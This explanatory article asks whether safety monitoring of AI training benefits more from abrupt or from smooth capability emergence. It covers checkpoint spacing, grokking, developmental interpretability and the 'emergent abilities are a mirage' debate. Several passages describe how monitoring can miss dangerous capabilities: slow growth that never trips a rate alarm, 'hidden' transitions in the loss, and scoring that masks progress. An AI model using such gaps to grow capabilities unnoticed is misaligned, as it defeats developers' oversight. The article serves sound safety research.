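# Should safety monitoring prefer abrupt or smooth capability emergence during training?

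## What does it mean for a capability to emerge abruptly or smoothly?

A capability emerges abruptly when it goes from nearly absent to nearly complete within a small fraction of training or over a small increase in model size. It emerges smoothly when its score climbs gradually enough that earlier measurements help predict later ones. The difference matters most to people who test unfinished models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model whose abilities arrive without warning could move from one risk class to the next before anyone has had the chance to prepare.

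### Training, checkpoints and tests

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. They start out random, and a training run adjusts them automatically in one continuous process. No programmer sets them by hand, as CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains. At each step, the training program takes a batch of data, computes the loss, a measure of how badly the network does on that batch, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced it.

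Language models begin with pretraining, a long run on a huge body of text in which the task is always to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, that token's contribution to the loss is −ln *p*, or 0.69 when *p* is one half and 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. The loss is the average of these contributions. It usually falls steadily, but it is a very coarse summary of what the model can do. Pretraining doesn't specifically target abilities such as addition or programming, and individual abilities can change sharply while the loss falls steadily.

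After pretraining, developers usually train the model further with reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a person or a program rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more probable. In mathematics and programming, the rating can come from an automatic check of the final answer, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Abilities can also appear or strengthen during this later training, so the finished model may have dangerous abilities that a test at the end of pretraining did not find.

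A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at one point in a training run. Testers can load it and score it on tasks while the run continues. They try to bring out the most the checkpoint can do through careful prompting, extra tools or a little additional training (elicitation), because a less thorough test understates a capability. Then they compare the result with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has said that stronger safeguards are needed. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, for instance, defines "Critical Capability Levels" at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports that developers' policies commonly provide for tests during training as well as before and after release.

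### What the label depends on

Suppose a language model is learning to decode five-letter words written in a simple cipher. Training lasts 100,000 steps, and the developers test a checkpoint every 10,000 steps. The model decodes 0% of the test words at steps 10,000 and 20,000, 1% at step 30,000, 2% at step 40,000 and 95% at step 50,000. Plotting these five scores would make the emergence look abrupt.

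Now suppose the developers had also kept a checkpoint every 1,000 steps across the gap, and tested those:

| Training step | Words decoded | Average probability of each correct letter |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 2% | 0.46 |
| 41,000 | 4% | 0.52 |
| 42,000 | 7% | 0.58 |
| 43,000 | 11% | 0.64 |
| 44,000 | 17% | 0.70 |
| 45,000 | 25% | 0.76 |
| 46,000 | 37% | 0.82 |
| 47,000 | 50% | 0.87 |
| 48,000 | 66% | 0.92 |
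| 49,000 | 82% | 0.96 |
| 50,000 | 95% | 0.99 |

The same run now shows a gradual rise instead of a jump because the measurements are closer together. If a rise takes *w* steps and testers measure every *d* steps, about *w*/*d* measurements fall within it. When that ratio is below one, any rise looks like a jump, however gradual it was. Testing more often does not remove every jump, because a change that took 200 steps would still look abrupt in the table above. There is also no agreed share of a run that counts as "small". The cipher ability took a tenth of this run to emerge, but the same rise would take only a hundredth of a million-step run. A curve can therefore be abrupt relative to the whole run and still look smooth to someone who tests often enough.

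Published checkpoints are often too far apart to show whether a capability emerged abruptly or smoothly. Pythia, a family of open language models released for the study of training, has unusually many checkpoints. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) describes 154 for each model: one before training, ten at doubling intervals up to step 512, and then one every 1,000 steps up to 143,000, with 2.1 million tokens in each step. Even so, Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, found that the ability to continue a random sequence seen earlier in the text was nearly absent in five Pythia suites at 1.07 billion tokens and fully present at the next checkpoint he examined, at about 2.1 billion. These are steps 512 and 1,000, and there is no public checkpoint between them to show whether the ability grew gradually.

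Other suites are much coarser. SmolLM3's checkpoints are 40,000 steps, or about 94 billion tokens, apart, and *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of changes around Pythia's thousandth step, did not use the suite for that reason. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) left out the Bloom models because their available checkpoints probably all come after the change under study. An ability that appears before the first checkpoint looks as if it had always been there. Widely spaced checkpoints can still be useful for questions that need less detail. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) used checkpoints roughly 20 billion tokens apart, on the expectation that this would be enough to establish the order in which simple skills appear.

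Whether a capability appears to emerge abruptly or smoothly also depends on which quantity is measured. In the cipher example, the probability of each correct letter rose from 0.12 at step 10,000 to 0.46 at step 40,000, while the share of whole words decoded stayed near zero because only complete words were scored. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) found something similar in real models. On six tasks where small models scored close to chance, the loss on the correct answers was nevertheless improving.

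A tester could track the mechanism inside the network that does the decoding instead of the network's outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, stresses that behaviour and mechanism need not change together or equally fast. A mechanism can form gradually while the behaviour it produces appears suddenly, once the mechanism is nearly complete. Similarly, in some controlled experiments many small components each strengthened gradually, but their combined effect on the loss was sharp. "Abrupt" therefore describes a particular measured curve, and another curve from the same training run may not be abrupt.

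Capability can be plotted against time, where the points are checkpoints of one training run, or against scale, where they are separate finished models, each larger or trained with more computation than the last. Most of the public argument about emergence has concerned scale. Wei and colleagues defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) report in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* that this is the most common definition in the research literature.

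That definition does not mention speed, but CSET points out that Wei and colleagues meant to exclude abilities that grow gradually with scale, and that their claim is interesting mostly because the abilities appear suddenly and unpredictably. In the study of complex systems, where the term comes from, emergence need not be sudden or unpredictable. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the example of a fluid, whose pressure and flow emerge from the motion of its molecules without needing an abrupt change. The paper identifies emergence by a new, compressed description of the system that still predicts its behaviour. Much of the disagreement over whether language models show "emergence" is between people using the word in these different senses, and only the sense involving abrupt jumps matters for monitoring.

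Resolution also matters on the scale axis, where it is harder to improve because each extra data point requires training another model. The standard example is three-digit addition in OpenAI's GPT-3 family. According to Krakauer and colleagues, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. The scores did jump between those models, but the last two differ in size by a factor of about thirteen, so we can't tell from these results how abruptly accuracy rose between those two sizes.

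A jump on one axis does not imply a jump on the other. The largest GPT-3 model might have learned addition slowly throughout its training run, and comparing finished models cannot show whether it did. The same limit applies to developers' announcements. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, quoted in Zvi (2026), *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes a "capability jump" from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, but this compares two finished models. Someone testing checkpoints during a training run cannot infer from such a jump how fast the ability arrived within either model's run.

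### Grokking and phase transitions

In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but starts to answer unseen examples correctly only after much more training. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) introduced the term in *Grokking*, where they trained small networks to fill in the blanks in tables of arithmetic and similar operations.

In their best-known example, a network learned division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at 97, from half of all the possible problems. It answered the training problems almost perfectly in fewer than 1,000 steps. On problems it had not seen, it improved very little until step 100,000 and reached near-perfect accuracy close to step 1,000,000. The rise looks steep on a logarithmic time axis, where each factor of ten takes up the same width, but on an ordinary axis it could spread over as much as nine tenths of the run. This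 example is better evidence that generalisation can come late than that it comes suddenly, though other instances of grokking are sharper. Testers can miss late generalisation if they stop too early, and can miss a sudden change as it happens if they test too rarely.

In physics, a phase transition is a change of matter from one state to another as a condition such as temperature varies, as when water boils. Machine-learning researchers also use the term for rapid qualitative changes in a network's behaviour or internal structure, even when those changes are not discontinuous in the physicist's sense.

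"Phase transition" is only an analogy when applied to a single training run. Lavie and colleagues explain in an appendix that a true phase transition exists only in the limit of an infinitely large system, and that measurable quantities in finite systems typically vary smoothly. In their theory of a small network learning to copy the preceding token, each possible pattern *m* of internal connections has a probability proportional to exp(−Λ*s*(*m*)), where *s*(*m*) is a kind of penalty and Λ is a number that grows with the length of the training sequences. Typical departures from the lowest-penalty pattern shrink as 1/√Λ, so the switch from one favoured pattern to another is blurred at any finite Λ and becomes exact only as Λ goes to infinity.

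In this theory, the amount of training data plays the role that temperature plays for water. The theory compares networks trained on different amounts of data, whereas a training run is one finite network following one path over time. The analogy still has some basis, because the predicted drop in loss, at about 300 training examples, also appeared in networks that the team trained by ordinary methods. But a steep stretch in a graph of test scores is not by itself evidence of a phase transition in the physical sense.

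### Noticing a change and forecasting it

The developers who test the cipher ability every 10,000 steps will notice it at step 50,000. Noticing it then is useful, but it is not a forecast, which must be recorded before the ability arrives. A forecast's value depends on its lead time, the amount of training between the warning and the ability's arrival.

The developers who test every 1,000 steps are better placed to predict the next score, because smooth improvement lets them extrapolate a short distance, though it doesn't guarantee that longer projections will be accurate. By step 44,000 they have seen scores of 2%, 4%, 7%, 11% and 17%, and each of the latest scores is a little over one and a half times the one before. Projecting that ratio gives about 26% for the next checkpoint, close to the true figure of 25%. For step 48,000 it gives 98%, but the true figure is 66%.

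Howe compared noticing a change with forecasting it in 30 small language models that learned to continue repeated sequences in an artificial language. The models were identical except for their random starting points. One rule was based on a drop in the training loss. The other was based on a precursor, an internal component that attends to the preceding token and that the ability relies on. Both rules ranked the runs equally well from earliest to latest, but the loss rule gave a median warning of 50 steps and the precursor rule gave 975, about 15% of the training time. Howe calls the loss rule a "nowcast" because it detects the change while it is already happening.

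A forecaster could get lead time simply by raising an alarm in every run, so they also have to count false alarms, which are warnings in runs where the capability never arrives. Very little published work meets this standard. Barez and colleagues observe that nearly all demonstrations of early warning are retrospective. Researchers study the finished mechanism, work out what to look for, and then go back through the saved checkpoints. This shows that a signal was present, but not that anyone monitoring the run would have known to look for it at the time.

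### Three meanings of "prefer"

The claim that safety monitoring should "prefer" abrupt or smooth emergence can mean at least three things, and people often confuse arguments for one with arguments for another.

Preferring abrupt or smooth emergence can mean hoping for one over the other. The network and the tests are fixed, and the question is which pattern would be better for monitoring. A jump in the cipher score from 2% to 95% is impossible to overlook. A slow climb is easier to miss at any single checkpoint but easier to project forward.

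A preference for abrupt or smooth emergence can also guide how developers train a model. They choose the training data, its order and the rewards, and they might use those choices to spread a capability's rise over more of the run or to compress it. Whether they can do so reliably, and how much it would reduce the model's quality, are engineering questions.

The preference can also be about what to measure, without changing the training. The monitor decides whether to track the share of words decoded, the probability of each letter or the state of an internal mechanism, and how often. Someone could consistently believe that dangerous abilities will tend to arrive in jumps, that developers should not distort training to prevent this, and that monitors should therefore track a quantity that changes before the jump.

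## Why might a safety team want jumps, or want to avoid them?

A safety team might want jumps because a jump is a definite event to investigate, or want to avoid them because a gradual rise leaves more time to react. Both arguments appear in a 2023 research proposal and in other researchers' comments on it.

### The case for jumps

*Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel et al., 2023) proposed studying a neural network by following how its internal structure forms during training, one phase transition at a time. Most research on how networks work internally starts from a finished model and tries to work out what its parts do. The proposal instead borrows from developmental biology, which explains an adult organism by the stages of its growth from an embryo.

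"Towards Developmental Interpretability" gives three reasons for studying transitions. First, they exist. Its examples include the ability of language models to learn from earlier text in their input, and the chess knowledge acquired by AlphaZero, a game-playing program. Second, transitions should be easy to find. In physics, some measurable quantities grow without limit near certain phase transitions, and the paper suggests looking for similar signals in networks, though it acknowledges that the way to construct the finer ones was not yet known. Third, transitions may be universal. Networks might develop the same structures in run after run, just as the organs of all mice fit together in the same way even though every mouse is different. If so, a safety team could use the transitions in one run to learn what to expect in the next.

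Their reason for expecting jumps at all comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe founded. It describes an idealised learner that weighs every possible setting of the parameters against the data. Each family of similar settings has a score, and lower is better. Leaving out smaller terms, the score is

*F* = *nL* + *λ* ln *n*

where *n* is the number of training examples, *L* is the family's average loss on them, and *λ* measures its complexity (researchers have since tried to estimate a local version of *λ* during training). The learner's confidence in a family is proportional to exp(−*F*).

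Suppose a simple solution has a loss 0.01 higher than a complex one, and the complex solution's *λ* is larger by 20. The two scores are equal at about 19,800 examples. Increasing the data by 8%, from 19,000 examples to 20,600, changes the odds from more than 1,000 to one in favour of the simple solution to more than 1,000 to one in favour of the complex one, although neither solution has changed.

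It is also uncertain whether the theory applies to a single training run. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that most transitions within a run are transitions in Watanabe's sense, because the same geometry of the loss shapes both. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher who later reviewed the post for the online forum LessWrong, listed the link between the idealised learner and real training as a missing piece of the theory. Late in 2023 Murfet, a mathematician who co-wrote the proposal, wrote that nobody had yet established such transitions outside toy networks, though he was reasonably confident that they occur. An alarm doesn't need the theory to be right, since any fast change can set it off, but the hopes for easy detection and universality depend much more on the theory.

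A reliable signal of jumps could save a great deal of testing. Suppose a run produces 200 checkpoints and a thorough test of each takes three days, or 600 days in total. If a signal that takes little compute identifies five jumps, testing only the checkpoints just before and after each one would take 30 days. Hoogland and colleagues argue that evaluators could learn when to look by detecting transitions, and where to look by tracing each change to a subset of the parameters.

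A short, localised change also allows a cleaner comparison between checkpoints. The checkpoints just before and after it share nearly all their training, so any difference in behaviour probably comes from the little that changed between them. When an ability builds up over half a run, many other things change with it.

The comparison helps less if the change affects most of the network, which Hoogland and colleagues list as one way their programme could fail. Researchers would then have to reinterpret the whole model after every transition. As evidence against this possibility, they cite experiments in which networks performed very well even though training could move their parameters only within a space of very few dimensions. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because moving along one direction in such a space can change every parameter.

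Jumps might be most useful for finding abilities that nobody thought to test. A team with a good test of hacking skill can run it on each checkpoint, but for an ability with no test, the team needs some other reason to look, which a jump might provide. In a comment on *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, a 2023 post by Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden, a reader asked whether a measure of a network's complexity could expose new abilities that no existing benchmark covers. The reply was that the researchers hoped so.

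The proposal's most ambitious suggestion is that developers could step in to prevent a dangerous ability from forming, or abort the run when they detect the transition. A developer who learns of a jump just after it happens can still halt training and return to an earlier checkpoint, but preventing the ability requires a warning beforehand. Mikhail Samin, another commenter, asked whether the authors expected to find the conditions for a transition before it happened. Murfet answered that scores on training and test data lag behind transitions. He said the theory's own measures seemed to respond earlier, but he did not know whether that would be early enough to detect a structure as it starts to form.

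### The case for smoothness

John Wentworth, also an alignment researcher, gave what he called a hand-wavy argument in a comment on the proposal. He argued that a network changes slowly between transitions, so observers can see where its behaviour is heading and have plenty of time to respond. During a transition it changes suddenly, so extrapolation quickly fails and observers lose the time to respond.

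Suppose the developers of the cipher model in the previous section plan to strengthen their safeguards when it decodes 25% of words, and consider 80% dangerous. The model reaches 25% at step 45,000 and is just past 80% at step 49,000, so they have nearly 4,000 steps to act. If the whole rise had taken 200 steps, they would have had almost no time, however often they tested.

By the same reasoning, *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes dangerous skills as far harder to manage and contain when a model gains them suddenly. Barez and colleagues conclude that if a little extra training can add a capability, a reassuring test result from an intermediate checkpoint offers only limited assurance about the finished model.

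A safety team may be able to anticipate a jump if something else changes smoothly and predictably. The 2025 review suggests looking for levels of the loss at which particular classes of ability, such as advanced reasoning, tend to appear. Howe notes that the loss curve rarely shows a visible sign that an ability is about to appear, but the loss could still help a team predict when it will if earlier runs had established the level to watch for.

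The case for smoothness also depends on somebody using the extra time. A slow rise in capability helps a developer who keeps measuring and has decided in advance what to do at each level, but it helps much less if the developer tests only the finished model.

### Wanting to detect jumps is different from hoping for them

Wentworth concluded that safety teams should concentrate on transitions, because forecasting fails there and those are the points a team most needs to detect. He thought that Hoogland and colleagues had undersold the case for studying them. A team can accept this argument and still want fewer transitions.

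Hoogland (2023), in *Developmental Interpretability*, includes preventing the sudden onset of dangerous capabilities among the programme's aims. *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* argues for detecting transitions on the grounds that most of the risk lies in sudden, unwanted changes to a model's values or capabilities. This is a reason to measure jumps, but it would be a reason to hope for them only if the same ability were more likely to escape notice when it arrived gradually.

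### Growth that sets off no alarm

Gradual changes might well go unnoticed. Hoogland and colleagues concede that perhaps only a few large structures form in transitions, while the network acquires almost everything else gradually, with no discrete marker. If so, a team that relied on transitions to decide when to look would miss most of what the model learned.

Suppose an alarm goes off when a test score rises by at least ten percentage points between consecutive checkpoints. A model that gains two points per checkpoint can go from 20% to 60% over twenty checkpoints without setting it off. A team that had decided to act at 40% would have acted after ten.

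Alarms that respond to the speed of change miss slow growth, but tests against a fixed level are much less affected by it. Developers' capability thresholds are fixed levels, so the danger of unnoticed growth is greatest for abilities that have no threshold and no test. For those abilities, a sudden change inside the network might prompt someone to investigate, while a slow one probably would not. This seems to me the best reason to hope for jumps, though it applies only if the jump is visible in something the team already measures.

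A safety team that monitors only the loss may miss some jumps. Murfet expects some transitions to be "hidden", because the loss averages performance over many thousands of smaller tasks, and a new mechanism that helps with one of them may hardly change it. If the loss were a plain average over 10,000 tasks, and the loss on one task suddenly fell from 4 to 1, the average would fall by only 0.0003.

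### Too many jumps, or too few that matter

Even a sensitive detector could be useless if it went off constantly. Hoogland and colleagues worry that transitions might occur almost all the time in some part of the network, with no effective way to decide which deserve attention. A reader raised a similar objection in October 2023, when Timaeus, a research organisation set up to pursue the programme, announced its launch.

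Murfet replied that it was too early to know how many transitions a large language model undergoes. He expected them to vary widely in size and the largest to be the easiest to find. He argued that small transitions would not give researchers too many alarms because they are hard to detect, but this also makes missed alarms more likely. Murfet himself said the programme could fail if the transitions that matter for alignment were all so small that finding them would take a lot of computation or very sophisticated methods.

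Dangerous capabilities may also emerge without a jump. One reader of *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* asked why they should arrive in discrete transitions at all, since grokking seemed to involve a general solution gaining strength continuously. Hoogland conceded that not all of them need to, but argued that the ones that do are more dangerous because nobody can anticipate them, so they are the most important place to start. Gradual strengthening inside the network also doesn't rule out a jump in behaviour.

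Hoogland's answer is a reason to prioritize jumps, but it doesn't establish how many dangerous abilities appear that way. Breaking into computer networks takes many skills, such as reading code and guessing how an administrator has set up a machine. Each skill could appear in a jump, but if the jumps happened at different times, a score averaged over the skills would still rise gradually.

Timaeus considered this uncertainty the strongest criticism of its programme. In its launch announcement, it wrote that transitions certainly exist in neural network training, but that it was not yet clear how common they are or whether they make a good target for alignment work. In a progress report four months later, Timaeus wrote that its research had significantly reduced its uncertainty about how common and detectable transitions are. This self-assessment concerned transitions in general and does not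 settle whether dangerous capabilities arrive in them.

Kosoy doubted that transitions should be the central object of study. She agreed that they were interesting and possibly crucial to understand, but thought a broader view might be better. Singular learning theory might explain how networks generalise whether or not they learn in transitions. Kosoy would have put more emphasis on that, because methods for making a model safe have to keep working in circumstances that its training did not cover. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a paper on how training data shapes networks, similarly treats maintaining desired behaviour in novel contexts as the core challenge of alignment. On this view, a safety team needs to know more than how fast a capability arrives, because a model could acquire a skill slowly while its testers watched and still use it in ways they did not expect.

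### The premises to test

The two cases depend on five factual premises, and evidence could support some of them while undermining others.

1. **Jumps are real.** A sudden rise in a score has to come from a sudden change in the model. If it comes from the scoring method or from widely spaced checkpoints, better measurement will remove it, and there is much less to detect or to fear.

2. **Jumps are visible in time.** A signal that coincides with the jump is enough for choosing which checkpoints to test. Preventing the capability requires an earlier signal, with few false alarms.

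3. **Jumps are tied to dangerous capabilities.** Most of the clearest examples involve simple abilities, such as arithmetic or continuing a repeated sequence. They matter to a safety team only if abilities such as hacking arrive in a similar way, or depend on something that does.

4. **Smooth trends continue.** A capability that has risen slowly so far could still jump later. Google DeepMind's safety planning relies on a broad assumption of continuity.

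5. **Smooth trends map onto thresholds.** An accurate forecast of the loss or of a test score is useful only if developers know which value corresponds to a dangerous level of ability.

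## When is a jump produced by the way a capability is scored?

A test score can jump even when the model is improving steadily. The dispute over emergent abilities, which began with a set of graphs in 2022, is mainly about how often this happens.

### The 2022 graphs and the 2023 reply

Wei and colleagues gathered results for five families of language models and plotted test scores against training computation. In eight of their graphs, smaller models do about as well as random guessing and larger ones do far better. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 began to succeed at 13 billion parameters and Google's LaMDA at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 billion to 280 billion did much better. They concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating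 from the smaller models, and warned that risks could emerge too.

In Word in Context, one of the eight tests, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 failed the test even with 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the reason. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance without the design changes GPT-3's developers had proposed.

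Wei and colleagues anticipated the main objection to their graphs, which is that a test that gives credit only for an exact match can make small, compounding improvements look like a jump. They considered this an incomplete explanation at best, because several of their examples were classification tasks, where the model only has to choose an option.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) developed the objection into a theory with testable predictions in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that the apparent jumps come mainly from the researcher's choice of score, and that small test sets and a shortage of large models exaggerate them. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

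### How exact matching creates a jump

Suppose an answer has *L* tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It gets the first two right with probability *p* × *p*, the first three with probability *p*³, and the whole answer with probability *p*ᴸ. The average number of wrong tokens is *L*(1 − *p*). For a ten-token answer, the two scores behave very differently:

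| Probability of each token being right | Exact-match score | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

Raising *p* by one percentage point adds about 0.02 points to the exact-match score when *p* is 0.50, but more than 6 points when *p* is 0.95. The cipher example in the first section follows the same rule with *L* = 5. At step 47,000 the model gave each correct letter a probability of 0.87 and decoded 50% of words, which matches 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50.

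Schaeffer and colleagues assumed that the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters, *N*. If the loss is (*c*/*N*)ᵃ, where *c* and *a* are positive constants, then *p* = exp(−(*c*/*N*)ᵃ) and the exact-match score is exp(−*L*(*c*/*N*)ᵃ). A longer answer therefore lowers the score in the same way as a smaller model, and shifts the curve towards larger models without changing its shape on a logarithmic axis. The same few models may therefore lie on the gentle upper part of the curve for one-digit answers, but on the flat bottom and steep middle for five-digit answers.

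The paper acknowledges that real errors are not independent. If a model that gets one token wrong tends to get others wrong too, it will produce more perfect answers than *p*ᴸ predicts. If the tokens are always either all right or all wrong, the exact-match score is *p* and the scoring effect disappears. The effect should be strongest for long answers that can go wrong in many unrelated places.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the theory on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped between the smaller models and the largest. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. By this measure, performance improved much more gradually with size.

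"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, and found possible jumps under at most 5 of its 39 preferred scoring methods. In a separate list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, more than 92% appeared under just two methods, exact match and multiple-choice grade. The paper adds that some curves will look like jumps by chance because researchers have so many to choose from. At least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring methods and about 10 model families give roughly 88,000 combinations.

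Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose by changing the scoring. They trained image-recognition networks of increasing size to identify handwritten characters, and accuracy rose gradually with size. When they gave credit only for identifying several characters in a row correctly, the ability seemed to appear suddenly as size increased.

The theory that scoring produces the jump is less convincing for multiple-choice tests. These tests give full credit when the correct option has the highest probability and none otherwise, so the score on one question can flip from 0 to 1 after a tiny change in the model. But an exam averages over hundreds of questions, so the average should still rise gradually unless many of them flip at about the same model size. If they do flip together, that needs its own explanation.

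Schaeffer made a stronger claim in public than in the paper. He told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that "the mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper says explicitly that language models may still have emergent abilities, and that its argument concerns some of the examples claimed so far.

### Success rates too low to see

A small test can also hide steady progress. If a model solves 0.1% of problems, a test of 100 problems will show no successes about 90% of the time, because 0.999¹⁰⁰ is about 0.90. Testers would need about 3,000 problems for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. A score of zero out of 100 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic problems, every GPT-3 model they tested scored above chance.

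Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, instead sampled many more answers to each problem. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers until *r* of them pass and estimates the success rate as *r*/*K*, where *K* is the number of answers sampled. They set *r* to 1 or 2 and capped *K* at about 100,000, which let them measure success rates of around 1 in 100,000.

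Stopping at the first success (*r* = 1) makes the estimate too high on average, because a lucky early success produces a very high estimate. If the true rate is 1%, the average estimate is about 4.7%. A safety team that needs to know a capability's level as well as its trend should wait for more successes.

Hu and colleagues found that small models were improving on tasks where an ordinary test would have given them all zero. Using models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters, they predicted that a model with 2.4 billion would solve 5.987% of a set of programming problems, and it solved 5.990%. This was the best of their four predictions, and the worst, for naming films from emoji, was about 19% too high.

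These predictions assume that the success rate follows exp(−*cN*⁻ᵃ), which has the same form as the exact-match formula above. This formula also comes close to GPT-3's three-digit addition scores from the first section, which were 1%, 8% and 80%. A curve through the first two scores predicts about 72% for the largest model, so the jump to 80% is close to what steady improvement would have produced. However, this prediction was made after the third score was known, and it is fragile, since rounding in the 1% figure alone could move it anywhere between 63% and 81%.

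Hu and colleagues also tested eight tasks that required a model to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five of them, success grew faster with model size than the formula allows, which they call "accelerated emergence". They showed mathematically that combining several reasoning steps would have the opposite effect, because the hardest step eventually limits overall success. They suggest instead that a second mechanism inside the network takes over in larger models, but they tested this only by fitting curves. If they are right, a trend measured while the first mechanism dominates could badly underestimate later performance.

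Measuring a success rate of 1 in 100,000 by repeated sampling takes about 100,000 attempts per success, and testers need an automatic way to check each attempt. PassUntil also doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, where guessing among four options succeeds a quarter of the time.

### Jumps that remain under smoother scores

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* disputes several parts of Schaeffer and colleagues' 2023 analysis, including its use of a logarithmic vertical axis to show that accuracy improves smoothly. On such an axis, a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% can look modest. The objection is fair if the question is whether the score jumped. But the logarithmic axis also shows the difference between success rates of 0.1% and 1%, which someone trying to forecast the jump needs to know.

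Its objection to token edit distance is more serious. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. An answer of 2724 is only one token edit away from correct, but it is off by 7,000. A smoother score can therefore measure something other than the ability that matters.

The survey also criticises the formula that the 2023 paper used to identify jumps in BIG-Bench. The formula divides the range of scores by the typical change from one model to the next, and the survey reports that the paper looked for results above 100. In the survey's example, four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get only 8.5. The survey suggests that results between 20 and 100 might also count, but 8.5 is below that range too. The formula detects jumps poorly with so few models, so the small number it found in BIG-Bench is weak evidence that jumps are rare.

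Scores that give partial credit are not always smooth. Some tasks, including translation from French to English, seemed to show jumps even under such scores. The translation task was scored with BLEU, which compares short runs of words with a reference translation. In simulations, Schaeffer and colleagues found that BLEU falls sharply when the error rate per token rises only slightly, which makes the translation example weaker evidence of a jump in the capability itself.

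Du, Zeng and colleagues offer better evidence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters and tested a checkpoint of each on 12 tasks about every 43 billion tokens. On eight tasks, scores improved from the start as the pretraining loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar exam in Chinese, and a set of mathematical word problems in each language. On these, all three models scored no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

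Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams with continuous measures. The first, the probability that the model gave to the correct option, showed the same turning point. The second, the Brier score, adds up the squared errors in the probabilities, so lower is better. It improved before the loss reached 2.2, but this did not mean that the models were learning the answers.

On a question with four options, a model that puts all its confidence in one option at random gets a Brier score of 0 when it is right and 2 when it is wrong, or 1.5 on average. A model that gives every option a probability of 0.25 always gets 0.75. A model can therefore halve its Brier score by becoming less confident, without knowing more answers. Du and colleagues found that their models did no better than 0.75 until the turning point. Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score to argue that LaMDA's jumps disappeared,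 so some of that smoothness may also have come from changes in confidence.

Scores climb gradually after the turning point rather than jumping. Extrapolating from earlier scores would give no warning of the rise, but a team that kept testing could follow it. The loss value of 2.2 does not carry over directly to other models, because loss depends on the training text and how the developers divide it into tokens.

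Other results are also evidence that scoring alone does not explain every jump. The survey describes experiments by Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed a small collection of invented biographies into web text. Models memorised almost nothing from the biographies until the model, or the biographies' share of the text, was large enough, and the change was still sharp when the researchers measured it by the loss. Exact matching also cannot explain a jump when the answer is a single token. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines training runs of this kind, in which the probability of the correct token itself jumped between checkpoints.

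### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

Some jumps may appear because researchers usually train only one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small networks of each size to add numbers, varying only the random seed, which determines details such as the starting parameters. They then tested the networks on numbers longer than any in training. At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, those that had mostly learned the general method and those that had not.

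Suppose each training run either succeeds and scores 90% or fails and scores 2%, and the chance of success is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five increasing model sizes. The average score rises steadily, from about 11% to 81%. But a researcher who trains one model of each size has about a 40% chance of seeing 2% at the two smallest sizes and 90% at the two largest, which looks like a jump. The jump is real in that each model either has the ability or lacks it, but the probability of having it rises gradually with size.

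Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in their addition networks. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the share of successful runs and their average score mostly grew gradually. These two measures changed abruptly only when networks went from two layers to three and high scores first became possible. Most runs failed until the networks were larger still, so a single failed run doesn't show that models of that size can't learn the task.

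The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a continuous measure, so exact matching did not produce them.

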